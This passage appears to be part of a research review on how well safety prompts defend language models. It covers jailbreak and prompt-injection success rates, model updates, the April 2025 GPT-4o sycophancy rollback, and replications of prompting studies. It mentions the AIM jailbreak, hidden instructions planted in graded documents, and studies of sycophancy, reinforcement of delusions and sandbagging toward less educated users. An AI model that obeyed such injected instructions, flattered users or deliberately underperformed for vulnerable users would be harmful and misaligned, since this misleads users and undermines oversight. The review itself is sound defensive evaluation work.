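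In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personalities had a higher attack success rate than the default. Chance alone would produce a similar count. If the default were no different from the personalities, it would have the highest rate in only one combination in six, so some personality would beat it in 17 or 18 of the 21. The size of the changes is better evidence that personality matters. No personality was consistently safer or more dangerous, so a developer cannot solve the problem by avoiding certain traits.

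Fifteen role prompts shared by users also changed a success rate of 14%, with some lowering it by as much as 10 points and others raising it by as much as 50. The models were small, several were old, and none of the prompts was written for safety. The results still give developers good reason to test a defence inside the product's full system prompt.

### The case for an imperfect layer

Defenders can still want the prompt despite all this, because most people who try to misuse a model paste in something they found online rather than run an automated search against it. A sentence that stops most such attempts takes almost no effort to add. Shi and colleagues recommend *defence in depth*, combining several imperfect protections, from the model's training to the software around it, so that an attack has to get past all of them.

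Their own results give some support for this. Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist prompt injection, but the strongest attack method still succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar test, compared with 100% on Gemini 2.0. With the end-of-prompt warning, the rates fell to 6.2% on Gemini 2.5 and 10.8% on Gemini 2.0. The warning therefore accounted for nearly all of the reduction against this method, while the newer model lowered the rate by about five points with or without it. The newer model made a larger difference against the other two methods, cutting success from 96.8% to 59.6% and from 98.6% to zero without the warning. But on Gemini 2.0, the warning cut those rates to 8.4% and zero. Shi and colleagues report the combination only for the strongest method, so the evidence for using both layers is the drop from 10.8% to 6.2%. The two models also differ in more than this training, so the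 drop cannot be attributed to the training alone.

Layers of defense help less when they stop the same attacks. If a prompt and a filter each stop 90% of attacks independently, 1% get through, but if both stop the same 90%, 10% get through and the prompt adds nothing to the filter. A company that calls its safety prompt a useful layer should compare the complete system with and without the prompt, instead of testing the prompt on the model alone.

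The attacks in that comparison should resemble those the product receives. None of these studies drew its attacks from a product's traffic. MLCommons' set, which includes techniques from practitioners and community submissions, probably comes closest. A developer with access to logs could collect real attempts, write the prompt using some of them and test it on later ones. An adaptive test is still worthwhile, with the attacker's budget reported, because it shows how quickly the protection would fail against a determined attacker.

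The company also has to show how much the prompt reduces the model's usefulness. For jailbreaks, that means measuring false refusals, especially on harmless requests that resemble attacks. For prompt injection, it means measuring whether the model still completes the task during an attack, because the user has done nothing wrong and still wants it done. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, spotlighting cut the success of one attack method from 97.6% to 3%, but the model returned an empty response in 67.8% of the attacked runs, up from 7.8%. Shi and colleagues consider this a minor concern because empty responses did not become noticeably more common on ordinary emails. But a user with one malicious email in the inbox might get no summary.

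He and colleagues measured this effect directly by counting completed tasks. With no attack present, sandwiching reduced the number of tasks completed by one out of 97 on Qwen and by two on Llama, and spotlighting reduced it by four on each. These differences could be due to chance. Sandwiching also slowed Llama, increasing the average time for a workplace task from 12.5 seconds to 56.1 and token use by about 60%, but neither figure changed much on Qwen. Mia and colleagues add that an agent can take unsafe steps and still give a safe final answer, so tests should also check which tools it used and what it stored in memory.

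## Does a prompt still work after the model is updated?

Every result so far comes from tests on particular models, and providers replace their models every few months. The same prompt can have a weaker, stronger or opposite effect on the new model. Most of the evidence for this comes from coding and mathematics. Researchers have rarely tested one safety prompt and its baseline on successive versions of a model. One exception is the caution about false clinical details, which was tested on GPT-4o and later on GPT-5.

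### Why the effect can change

A prompt may make little difference after an update because the new model already behaves as intended. *Research and Insights*, a page of summaries from Wharton Generative AI Labs, describes about 40,000 trials in which models graded documents containing hidden instructions. The instructions raised the scores given by older and smaller models, such as GPT-4o mini, by nearly 20 percentage points on average, but barely affected most frontier models. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception, as long injections still worked on it in some positions. A sentence telling the model to ignore such instructions could therefore help GPT-4o mini a lot but most newer models hardly at all.

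A new model may also follow the instruction more literally. According to Anthropic's guide to the Claude 4 models, the company trained them to follow instructions more precisely than earlier ones, so customers may now have to ask for extras that older models added unprompted. An older model might take "Answer only if you are sure" as mild encouragement, while a more literal successor might decline whenever it has any doubt. This fits Hintsanen's results, in which GPT-4o obeyed the abstention instruction much more reliably than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Willison's notes on his conversation with the Claude Code team also report that lists of prohibitions, a common form of safety prompt, can lower the quality of the latest models' work.

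Some model updates don't disrupt existing prompts. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* warns that small prompt changes can make a big difference when moving from Opus 4.6 to 4.7, whereas its *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* says that Opus 4.8 works well with prompts written for 4.7. Both give general advice about performance, so developers still have to test their safety prompts on the new model.

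### When a better baseline looks like a weaker prompt

In the invented example, adding a sentence to the prompt cut sycophancy from 30% to 20%. The table shows three possible results of retesting that sentence after the provider releases a new model.

| Model | Sycophancy without the sentence | With it | Points removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 20% | 10 | 33% |
| New model, better baseline | 12% | 8% | 4 | 33% |
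| New model, sentence redundant | 12% | 12% | 0 | 0% |
| New model, sentence ignored | 30% | 29% | 1 | 3% |

With the better baseline, the sentence still removes a third of the sycophantic answers, but the benefit drops from ten points to four because there are fewer of them to remove. Someone who looked only at the points could conclude that the sentence has lost 60% of its effect. If the sentence is redundant, the developer can delete it, but if the model ignores it, the developer needs a different fix. The number of points removed is almost the same in these two cases, so a retest has to report the rate of sycophantic answers both with and without the sentence.

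A company that monitors only its live product, where the sentence is always present, would see the figure change from 20% to 8%, 12% or 29%. If it saw 12%, it might well credit the sentence, although the new model would have scored 12% without it.

### ChatGPT in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known study of *model drift*, and it includes an early test of whether a prompt still works after an update. Model drift is a change in the behaviour of a model that customers reach under the same name. The study compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one experiment, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, with and without an instruction to think step by step.

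| Model and version | Accuracy without the instruction | With it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 59.6% | 84.0% | +24.4 |
| GPT-4, June | 51.0% | 51.1% | +0.1 |
| GPT-3.5, March | 50.5% | 49.6% | −0.9 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 60.4% | 76.2% | +15.8 |

Over three months, the instruction stopped helping GPT-4 and started helping GPT-3.5. A better baseline can't explain why GPT-4 stopped benefiting, because its baseline fell. The June version of GPT-4 did not follow the instruction, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. It also called nearly every number composite. Half of the numbers were composite, so it scored about 50%, which is little evidence of how well it can do arithmetic.

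The instruction in the study that came closest to a mitigation was not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model" when responding to sensitive questions. GPT-4 complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June.

Safety baselines also changed between versions. Chen and colleagues asked each version 100 questions that a model should not answer directly, first plainly and then inside AIM, a jailbreak that casts the model as an amoral chatbot. With AIM, GPT-4 answered 78% in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 went only from 100% to 96%. A defence prompt that held GPT-4 to 30% in both months would have cut its answer rate by 48 percentage points in March and by one in June. AIM had the most votes on a public jailbreak site, so OpenAI may have trained against it specifically. If so, GPT-4's lower rate in June is weaker evidence of how it would handle new attacks.

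One apparent decline came from the grading. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that the testing site could not handle. With the marks removed, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% of the March programs.

### Coding techniques on three pairs of models

Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) ran a more systematic test in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*. They gave six models 218 Python tasks under five prompting techniques, including a plain request as the baseline. Three runs of each combination produced 19,620 responses. They then dropped 23 tasks for which at least one model had failed to return usable code, leaving 195.

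For each pair of models, the table gives the average change in the number of tasks solved relative to the plain request, with the older model first.

| Addition to the plain request | GPT-3.5 Turbo → GPT-4o | Qwen2 7B → Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B → Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two examples | +10% → +3% | −6% → +2% | +11% → +12% |
| Step-by-step thinking | −1% → −2% | −3% → −1% | +10% → −4% |
| Examples of right and wrong reasoning | +8% → +9% | −5% → +6% | +7% → +12% |
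| Step-by-step thinking written as code | −7% → −3% | 0% → −2% | +8% → −4% |

The paper concludes that such techniques help newer GPT models less, or even hurt them, but continue to help Qwen models. Its results are more mixed. Examples of right and wrong reasoning helped GPT-4o about as much as they helped GPT-3.5. Both kinds of examples made the older Qwen model worse and helped only after the update.

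Rudyk and colleagues suggest that newer GPT models now do by default what earlier models needed the techniques to do. If so, GPT-4o should have done clearly better than GPT-3.5 on the plain request, as with the redundant sentence in the invented table. But it solved about 83 tasks on average, compared with 82 for GPT-3.5. With two examples, GPT-4o solved fewer tasks than GPT-3.5 (85 compared with 90).

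These differences may also be due to chance. The two examples helped GPT-3.5 succeed on about eight more tasks and GPT-4o on about two more, and the paper reports no significance tests. It partly replicates a study by Khojah and colleagues, who tested GPT-4o on the same tasks and found that the two examples raised its success rate by nearly four percentage points. Rudyk and colleagues found about the same gain for GPT-3.5, but only about one point for GPT-4o. The two studies' results for GPT-4o therefore differ almost as much as Rudyk and colleagues' results for the two models.

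The Mistral pair is the hardest to interpret, because the newer model has about 123 billion parameters, the older one has seven billion, and the two needed different prompt formatting. All six models are now old. Updates may also affect techniques for writing correct code differently from an instruction not to flatter, because the coding techniques depend on the model's ability, while the instruction depends mostly on how the provider trained the model to treat users. The study is good evidence that a technique's effect has to be measured again on each model, but weak evidence about whether safety prompts will become more or less effective.

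Wharton's 2025 reports reach a similar conclusion by comparing kinds of models. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, from Wharton Generative AI Labs, asking for step-by-step thinking gave models without built-in reasoning a modest average improvement but made their answers more variable. Reasoning models gained very little and took 20% to 80% longer. The report's summary compares reasoning models with others and does not follow one model through its updates. In other reports, threats and offers of tips brought no significant improvement on hard benchmarks, although results on single questions swung widely. Expert personas gave no consistent gain in accuracy on six models and sometimes did harm, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine.

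### GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, tried to repair it with a new system prompt, and then withdrew it. This is the most prominent case of a provider using a prompt to repair a model it had just changed. According to OpenAI, the rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong.

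OpenAI traced the cause to training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI did not measure sycophancy before deciding to launch, so it had no figure to weigh against the favourable results. It has since added a sycophancy test and promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a release.

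The episode shows that a prompt is useful in an emergency, because OpenAI could change it faster than it could restore the older model. The company did not consider the new prompt sufficient, since it withdrew the model anyway. But restoring the older model might have been the better choice even if the prompt had worked well. How much the new prompt helped remains unknown. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the matter, OpenAI still promised to refine its system prompts as well as its training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy.

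For anyone with their own mitigation, the update matters more than the repair. If a developer had tested an instruction against flattery in early April, the result would have applied to a model that ChatGPT stopped using by the end of the fourth week of April and started using again a few days later.

### One name, several models

Providers often offer a general model name that they redirect to newer versions. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* announced a new snapshot behind the name "chat-latest" and said the company would keep updating it regularly. OpenAI recommends its GPT-6.2 models for products instead.

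A model's behaviour can change greatly while its name stays the same. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had a model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 20-turn conversations. They compared their October 2025 results for "gpt-5-chat-latest" with results from August for the same 14 opening messages. In August, the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcement of delusions, as helpful behaviour, such as pushback. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. "chatgpt-4o-latest" behaved about the same in both months, so differences in how the tests were run probably don't explain the change.

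Kirgis and colleagues did not test any mitigations, but a mitigation developed in August would have had a very different baseline in October. They also found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o through the API as in the ChatGPT app, so a stable result in one does not guarantee the same result in the other.

*Pinning* means requesting a dated snapshot of a model instead of using its general name. Developers may want to do this because a new version can be better on most measures but worse on some tasks, as OpenAI explained in 2023 in a passage quoted in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*. Pinning is not always possible. In another thread, *Feature Request*, a developer asks OpenAI for a dated version of "gpt-5-chat-latest" so that test results stay comparable.

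Pinned model versions also expire. The thread *Clarification needed* reproduces a notice that API access to four dated GPT-5 snapshots will end on 10 December 2026, 14 to 16 months after the dates in their names. OpenAI's *Deprecations* also listed a closing date of 30 November 2026 for the company's saved-prompt service and advised developers to move their prompts into their own code.

### When the grader is updated too

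A model grader is also a prompted model, so an update can change both the grader and the behavior it measures. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) keeps two grading prompts fixed and changes the model. The models rated how well passages answer search queries on a scale from 0 to 3, and people had already rated the same passages.

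Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement with the human ratings from 55.8% to 35.6% under a direct prompt. When the prompt had the model work through a list of questions, the same update raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%. Testing only one of the prompts would not have shown how the update affected the other.

Averages also hid changes in single ratings. When Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gave way to version 3.5, agreement under the direct prompt rose from 46.8% to 54.1% on one of the two datasets. Yet over both datasets, the newer model got 5.7% of the passages wrong that the older one had rated correctly. (The paper calls this a share of the older model's correct ratings, but its totals fit only if it is a share of all ratings.)

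Yu and colleagues examined why newer Gemini Flash models got some ratings wrong that older ones had got right. When the prompt used the list of questions, a third of these errors came from scoring slightly relevant passages as irrelevant, which supports the idea that some updates make models apply instructions more strictly. But another 14% came from scoring passages too generously. The errors were sorted by Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the models being studied, and the team checked only 50 by hand.

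In a sycophancy test, a stricter grader would raise the measured rate even if the tested model had not changed. Developers should therefore pin the grader's version separately and keep the raw responses. When they have to replace the grader, they can have the new one score the old responses and see how much the measured rate changes.

### A workable retest

A retest needs four conditions: the old snapshot with and without the mitigation, and the new one with and without it, all on the same items. The old snapshot is worth rerunning while it is still available, but its stored responses can be used once the provider has shut it down. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* calls the comparison of two runs of an unchanged model a *null test*. The difference between the runs should be close to zero, and any that remains shows how much apparent change is noise.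 In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June, but two runs of the same version differed on only 2.8% or 7.0% of answers, depending on the version.

Changes to the rest of the system prompt, the tools or the amount of reasoning can matter as much as a new model snapshot, so they are also reasons to retest. *A Calibrated Instrument* gives an example for reasoning, using a small Qwen model trained on medical advice, some of it harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A product that sometimes turns reasoning down to save money needs to be tested at both settings.

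Retests should cover every test item. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a signal, such as low confidence, that predicts which answers a model update will make worse, and found none that worked on every kind of task.

The developer should decide before the retest what result would retire the prompt. Suppose that a benefit of less than two percentage points is not worth having. One possible rule uses the 95% confidence interval for the benefit on the new model:

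- keep the prompt if the whole interval is above two points
- retire it if the whole interval is below two points
- collect more items if the interval includes two points

On the new model, which has the better baseline, adding the sentence reduced sycophancy from 12% to 8%. If the test had 200 items, of which the sentence fixed 14 and broke 6, the confidence interval for the reduction is −0.3 to 8.3 points, and the developer needs to test more items. With 1,000 items and the same proportions, the interval is 2.1 to 5.9 points, and the developer keeps the sentence. If the sentence had fixed 30 of the 1,000 items and broken 28, the interval would be −1.3 to 1.7 points, and the developer would remove the sentence.

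The rule doesn't depend on whether the benefit has shrunk since the old model, partly because a change in benefit is harder to measure. The difference between two benefits includes the errors of both. If each has a standard error of 3.1 points, as in the earlier 200-item example, and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 4.4 points. A fall from ten points to four could then easily be due to chance. The developer can still decide what to do, because the choice depends only on how the new model behaves with and without the sentence.

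The same rule needs a limit on false refusals, needless abstentions or rejected corrections. Keeping a sentence that seems redundant may be sensible when it targets a rare but serious harm, since a test of ordinary size could miss a small benefit. But if a newer model follows the sentence more literally, these errors can increase after the sentence has stopped helping.

A developer who cannot pin the model version has to watch for changes. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends *canary* cases, a few test messages whose answers are characteristic of the current model, along with alerts for unusual shifts in the product's statistics. A change in the canary answers is a reason to run the full test, but it does not show whether the mitigation has failed, since it may be unrelated to the behaviour the mitigation targets.

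## What happens when other researchers repeat prompting experiments?

When other researchers repeat a prompting experiment, they often find a much smaller effect than the original paper reported, or none. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on prompts meant to make models more accurate. Replications of safety prompt experiments are very rare.

### Five findings retested in 2024

In the main replication study, Vaugrante and colleagues retested five published findings on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3, all at temperature zero. Reasoning benchmarks contain many faulty questions (in one popular set, 10.9% had punctuation errors that a simple script could find), so the team picked 150 sound questions by hand from each of five benchmarks. A program graded the answers, GPT-4o graded those the program could not classify, and the team checked the grades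 by hand.

| What the prompt adds | Original finding | Average result in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | Accuracy improves by 35.93% on average | No change |
| An expert role | A model judges the answer better 48.5% of the time | Accuracy up 1 point |
| An emotional appeal | Performance improves by 115% on one benchmark | Accuracy up 1 point |
| The task a second time | Accuracy rises by 2.5 to 2.9 points | Significant gains for the two Llama 3 models only |
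| A biography of an educated or uneducated user | Answers are worse for uneducated users | A difference of 0.1 points, in the other direction |

The last finding is known as *sandbagging*, which here means giving worse answers to users who seem unable to check them.

Each average covers 4,500 answers with the prompt and 4,500 without it, so its margin of error is roughly two points, and a large average benefit would have been obvious. Results for one model on one benchmark are much less certain. For example, emotional appeals raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on commonsense questions by 8.7 points, but with 150 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 20 points. The published statistics appear to treat the two conditions as separate groups of questions. A paired analysis would have given narrower intervals from the same data.

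The study also found one apparent harm, an 11.3-point drop in Llama 3 70B's accuracy on one benchmark with the step-by-step suffix. The drop is statistically significant on its own, but six prompts, six models and five benchmarks allow 180 such comparisons, and about nine would be significant by chance.

### How EmotionPrompt reached 115%

The emotional appeals come from Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*. They wrote 11 additions to a prompt, such as "This is very important to my career", and called the method EmotionPrompt. The abstract reports a relative improvement of 115% on BIG-Bench, a collection of hard tasks on which 0 is the score for random guessing and 100 that of a human expert. The paper's results table gives these averages over six models:

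| Original prompts | Score without an appeal | Average over 11 appeals | Best appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 10.16 | 10.61 (+4%) | 11.92 (+17%) |
| Generated automatically | 2.39 | 5.20 (+118%) | 7.47 (+213%) |

The 115% is the average of 17% and 213%, and the same calculation reproduces the paper's other headline figure, 8% on a second benchmark. The average includes only results from the best appeal. The 213% is a gain of five points, which is large in relative terms because the starting score was close to random guessing. Even with the best appeal, the automatic prompts did worse than the human-written prompts did with no appeal.

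Vaugrante and colleagues recalculated the gain using the average over all 11 appeals and got 4.42% on BIG-Bench and 2.58% over all the benchmarks. This is a fairer summary, but it also leaves out the automatic prompts, so selective reporting alone does not explain the drop from 115% to 2.58%. If Li and colleagues had used the average appeal and kept both kinds of prompt, their BIG-Bench figure would have been 61%. For human-written prompts, which are closer to ordinary use, reporting only the best appeal raised the gain from 4% to 17%. The replication's gain of one point therefore contradicts the headline figure but is consistent with the original data.

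The paper also claims that emotional appeals make models more truthful, which comes closer to a safety claim. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Li and colleagues report average gains of 19 percentage points in truthfulness and 12 in informativeness, but they picked the best appeal separately for each measure. The appeal that made ChatGPT most informative raised its share of informative answers from 53% to 94% but lowered its share of truthful ones from 75% to 61%.

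Averaged over all 11 appeals and the three models tested, truthfulness rose from 69% to 72% and informativeness fell from 42% to 37%. For Vicuna, a small open model, truthfulness rose from 77% to 82% while informativeness fell from 32% to 5%. An answer that contains no information is rarely false, so this looks more like needless abstention than honesty.

### Why a replication can fail

A failed replication can mean that the original result was wrong or narrow, but it can also mean that newer models already do what the prompt asks. Vaugrante and colleagues leave this possibility out of their hypothesis, though they discuss it later. Their five findings probably don't share one explanation.

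The step-by-step suffix is the technique most likely to have become redundant. The original experiments used models from the time of GPT-3, which rarely reasoned unless told to. In the replication, GPT-4o's answers averaged 531 characters without the suffix and 931 with it, so it was already writing several sentences. But GPT-3.5 often did not reason unprompted, and the suffix brought no significant gain for that model either. The hand-picked questions may also have been too easy to leave much room for improvement.

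The replication barely retested the expert role, because it counted correct answers, whereas the original study compared the overall quality of answers. A role could make answers clearer and more detailed without making more of them correct. Later findings on accuracy are mixed. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) cites studies in which roles improved reasoning, and one by Zheng and colleagues in which personas in system prompts did not reliably improve factual answers.

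For sandbagging, the choice of questions seems to matter. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short user biographies before questions from TruthfulQA, the benchmark used in the original study. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all significantly less accurate when the biography described a less educated user than when there was no biography. On science exam questions, the drop was clear only for Claude. Vaugrante and colleagues tested the same Claude and Llama models on reasoning questions and found no effect. The effect may be real but mostly confined to questions that invite misconceptions. The studies also used different biographies, so testing this explanation would require the same biographies on both kinds of question.

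Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when no biography was given. Some of the drop in accuracy for this group therefore came from refusals rather than wrong answers.

Repeating the task seems to help mainly when the model does not reason first. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, gave seven models the whole prompt twice in a single input. Models process text from left to right, so a second copy lets them process the early words again with the whole prompt available. When told not to reason, the models did significantly better in 47 of 70 tests and significantly worse in none. With step-by-step reasoning, they did better in five of 28 tests and worse in one. The study used a lenient threshold for significance (10%), but 47 improvements are far more than chance would produce.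 It also included a good control, a prompt padded with full stops to the same length, which brought no improvement.

Vaugrante and colleagues let their models reason, which could explain why repetition had no effect on GPT-4o, but not why the Llama 3 models still benefited. The task also matters. *Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2024) repeated questions up to five times in tests of reading comprehension and factual recall, and found no significant effect on any of five models. Two of those models, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, improved with repetition in Leviathan and colleagues' tests. Repeating a question may not help when the model lacks the fact it needs.

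Rerunning each prompt on its original model, first with the old questions and then with new ones, would help distinguish between these explanations. Researchers can still do this for much of EmotionPrompt, because four of its six models have open weights. Vaugrante and colleagues tested none of those four, so their study cannot show whether emotional appeals ever worked on them.

### Debate and voting at equal cost

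In *multi-agent debate*, several copies of a model, or several different models, answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Du and colleagues reported in 2023 that debate improved reasoning and factual accuracy, which makes it a possible mitigation for hallucination. But three agents debating for three rounds make nine model calls, so a control with the same number of calls is a vote over nine independent answers.

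*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested debate against this control on 23 small open models. The first three rows of the table give accuracy, and the last row gives the share of checkable claims in biographies of computer scientists that matched a reference article.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Nine independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
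| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Commonsense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Biographies | 54.6% | 55.6% | 64.6% |

Debate did better than a single answer but no better than voting, and it used 3.4 times as many tokens because the agents had to read each other's answers. The biography result is harder to interpret because a single independent biography scores only 54.6%, so the control's extra ten points must come from how the researchers pooled the nine texts. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that reading other agents' drafts made the biographies much more accurate.

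The team nearly reported, incorrectly, that debate trailed voting by 1.84 points. In some long debates, the transcript had filled the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once, leaving no room for a final answer. The grading program counted the empty response as wrong. When the team reran the affected tests with a larger window, the gap fell to 0.06 points. A replication can therefore fail because of a technical setting that neither paper discusses.

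Ferreira and colleagues also gave the debating agents personas. Three almost identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.3 points on the three question-answering tasks, while very different ones lowered it less. Description length explained little of the difference between personas, but all the descriptions had 11 to 19 words, and no control used an irrelevant sentence of that length. The personas were also deliberately extreme (one was a Zen master who speaks in koans), so the result is weak evidence about ordinary expert roles.

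Other studies have the same problem of unequal baselines. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) audited nine studies of multi-agent systems. The system beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage vanished when the baseline could also draw several answers. In one of the audited studies, by Choi and colleagues, five agents averaged 67.0% accuracy alone and 71.5% after debating, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. However, a vote over their five answers from before the debate scored 74.7%.

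Some studies do find that debate beats voting when both use similar amounts of compute. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports 70.0% for debate and 68.7% for voting on a hard knowledge test. These are the best scores from several setups of each method, so some of the lead may be luck. In *MADIAVE* (2025), where GPT-4o inferred unstated attributes of products, two agents debating for five rounds (ten calls) scored 87.91%, compared with 86.69% for a vote over ten answers. When the same ten calls were arranged as two rounds among more agents, debate scored between 85.22% and 86.77%. If debate has an advantage over voting, it is small and depends on the setup.

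### What gets in the way

Missing information is the most common obstacle. Vaugrante and colleagues had to write some missing prompts themselves, and they found that some papers, including the one on EmotionPrompt, did not explain how answers were judged correct or incorrect.

Sometimes nobody outside the original team can run the model. Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that the original sandbagging study did not test publicly available models and reported no baseline without a biography. OpenAI has since retired text-davinci-003, one of the models in the original study of repeated tasks.

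Published code does not always let other researchers reproduce a study. Gao and Kreiss tried to rerun two studies of gender bias with the original code and data before changing the prompts. The overall patterns were consistent with the published ones, but some models gave noticeably different results. One study's code loaded several models from folders on the original researchers' computers, so Gao and Kreiss could repeat that experiment only with Flan-T5, a family of open models from Google. Researchers could catch such problems by trying to rerun their own work. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) includes a check of whether the study could be run again ten weeks later.

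### How often anyone has repeated a safety prompt

A search of the preprint server arXiv in early December 2026 found no study designed mainly to replicate a safety prompt. Its nine queries covered replications of prompting techniques, emotional appeals, personas, tips and threats, step-by-step reasoning, repeated prompts, sandbagging, and debate at equal cost. The search may have missed relevant studies because it covered only arXiv and no query named a particular prompt against jailbreaks, sycophancy or hallucination. By contrast, the number of arXiv papers matching "prompt engineering" rose from 83 in 2022 to 2,086 in 2025, according to *What You Prompt is What You Get* (2026).

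Other teams have retested Chain-of-Verification, self-reminder and spotlighting as part of larger studies. They found weaker effects than the original papers reported, but they used different models and tasks.

Such retests also have a bias, because researchers who propose a new method often include older ones for comparison and have more reason to tune their own method than to get the best from a rival's. Polat and colleagues compared Chain-of-Verification with their own database check and corrected a grading error that had counted against the older method, but readers cannot assume that every team will look for such errors.

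## What evidence should a safety claim about a prompt meet?

The claim "this sentence reduced flattery in our test" needs much less evidence than "telling models not to flatter works". Existing standards cover parts of what both claims need, but most are for measuring a model rather than the effect of a prompt.

### What existing standards ask for

NIST's draft AI 800-2 offers voluntary practices for running automated benchmarks. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against generalizing a result beyond what the benchmark covers. It also discusses how sensitive models are to wording. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to make repeated runs and systematic rewording basic requirements. The Princeton team had tested 14 models as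 agents, running each task five times, and found that agents often coped with real faults such as timeouts but failed when the request was reworded. The current draft treats rewording only as something to consider, so evaluators can follow it without running a paraphrase test.

The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is stricter about graders. It tells evaluators to use the same grader and scoring criteria for everything they compare, check automatic grades against human ones, and keep full logs with the model version, provider and settings. It suggests worst-case statistics for risk assessment. These practices make replication easier, but the guidance does not call for replication, a control prompt or a set of paraphrases. It notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show internal validity,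 external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if it isolates the cause it claims to isolate, and a control prompt is one way to show this.

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) gives medical researchers 19 main items and 50 subitems to report, and explicitly covers prompt engineering. Its checklist, *The TRIPOD-LLM Statement*, starts by having researchers name the task, the target population and the outcome. That alone would improve many claims about safety prompts, which often leave out whose conversations they cover. But a reporting guideline governs what researchers disclose, so they could comply without running any of the four tests if they clearly described what they did.

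REFORMS, a 2024 checklist of 32 questions by Kapoor and colleagues, does the same for science that uses machine learning. It covers reproducibility, leaks between training and test data, and how far results generalise. Of the four tests, it is most relevant to repetition by others, because it calls for the code and data they would need.

Bean and colleagues' *Measuring What Matters* (2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks for *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. This problem comes before all four tests. Shapira and colleagues' prompts reduced overly positive feedback but barely changed how much the models validated users with personal problems, so "reduces sycophancy" would have been true of only one of the two measures. Under the Network's guidance, evaluators define what they are measuring and measure its components separately.

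For system prompts in products, Neumann and colleagues want developers to document each version, what changed, why, and who approved it. They also want evidence of how reliably the prompt produces the intended behaviour, tests across contexts and languages, and new tests after updates to the prompt or its setting. The call for new tests after updates comes closest to requiring a test on changed models. They worry mainly that a regulator who reads the prompt instead of testing the product will certify what the developer intended.

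### Five claims and the evidence for each

The following evidence requirements are a proposal, not an existing standard. Meeting each one permits a particular wording of the safety claim. The numbers are defaults, which testers can change if they state their reason.

| Permitted wording | Evidence needed | Suggested minimum |
|---|---|---|
| "It reduced the behaviour in this test" | Full text, model snapshot, the same items with and without the prompt, confidence interval | 200 items not used for tuning, 100 human-labelled responses per condition |
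| "This instruction reduced it" | Matched controls, and an ablation of each part | Two control prompts |
| "This kind of instruction reduces it" | A set of paraphrases, with the mean and the worst case | Ten wordings of the mitigation |
| "It works across models" | Separate results for each model, and a retest after an update | Models from five developers, plus one successor |
| "Established" | Replication by people with no stake in the result | One direct and one conceptual replication, each able to detect half the reported effect |

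The claims build on one another, except that testing paraphrases and testing other models extend a claim independently. A company that ships one fixed text on several models can skip the paraphrases and still claim that the text works across models. Calling a kind of instruction established requires all the evidence in the table.

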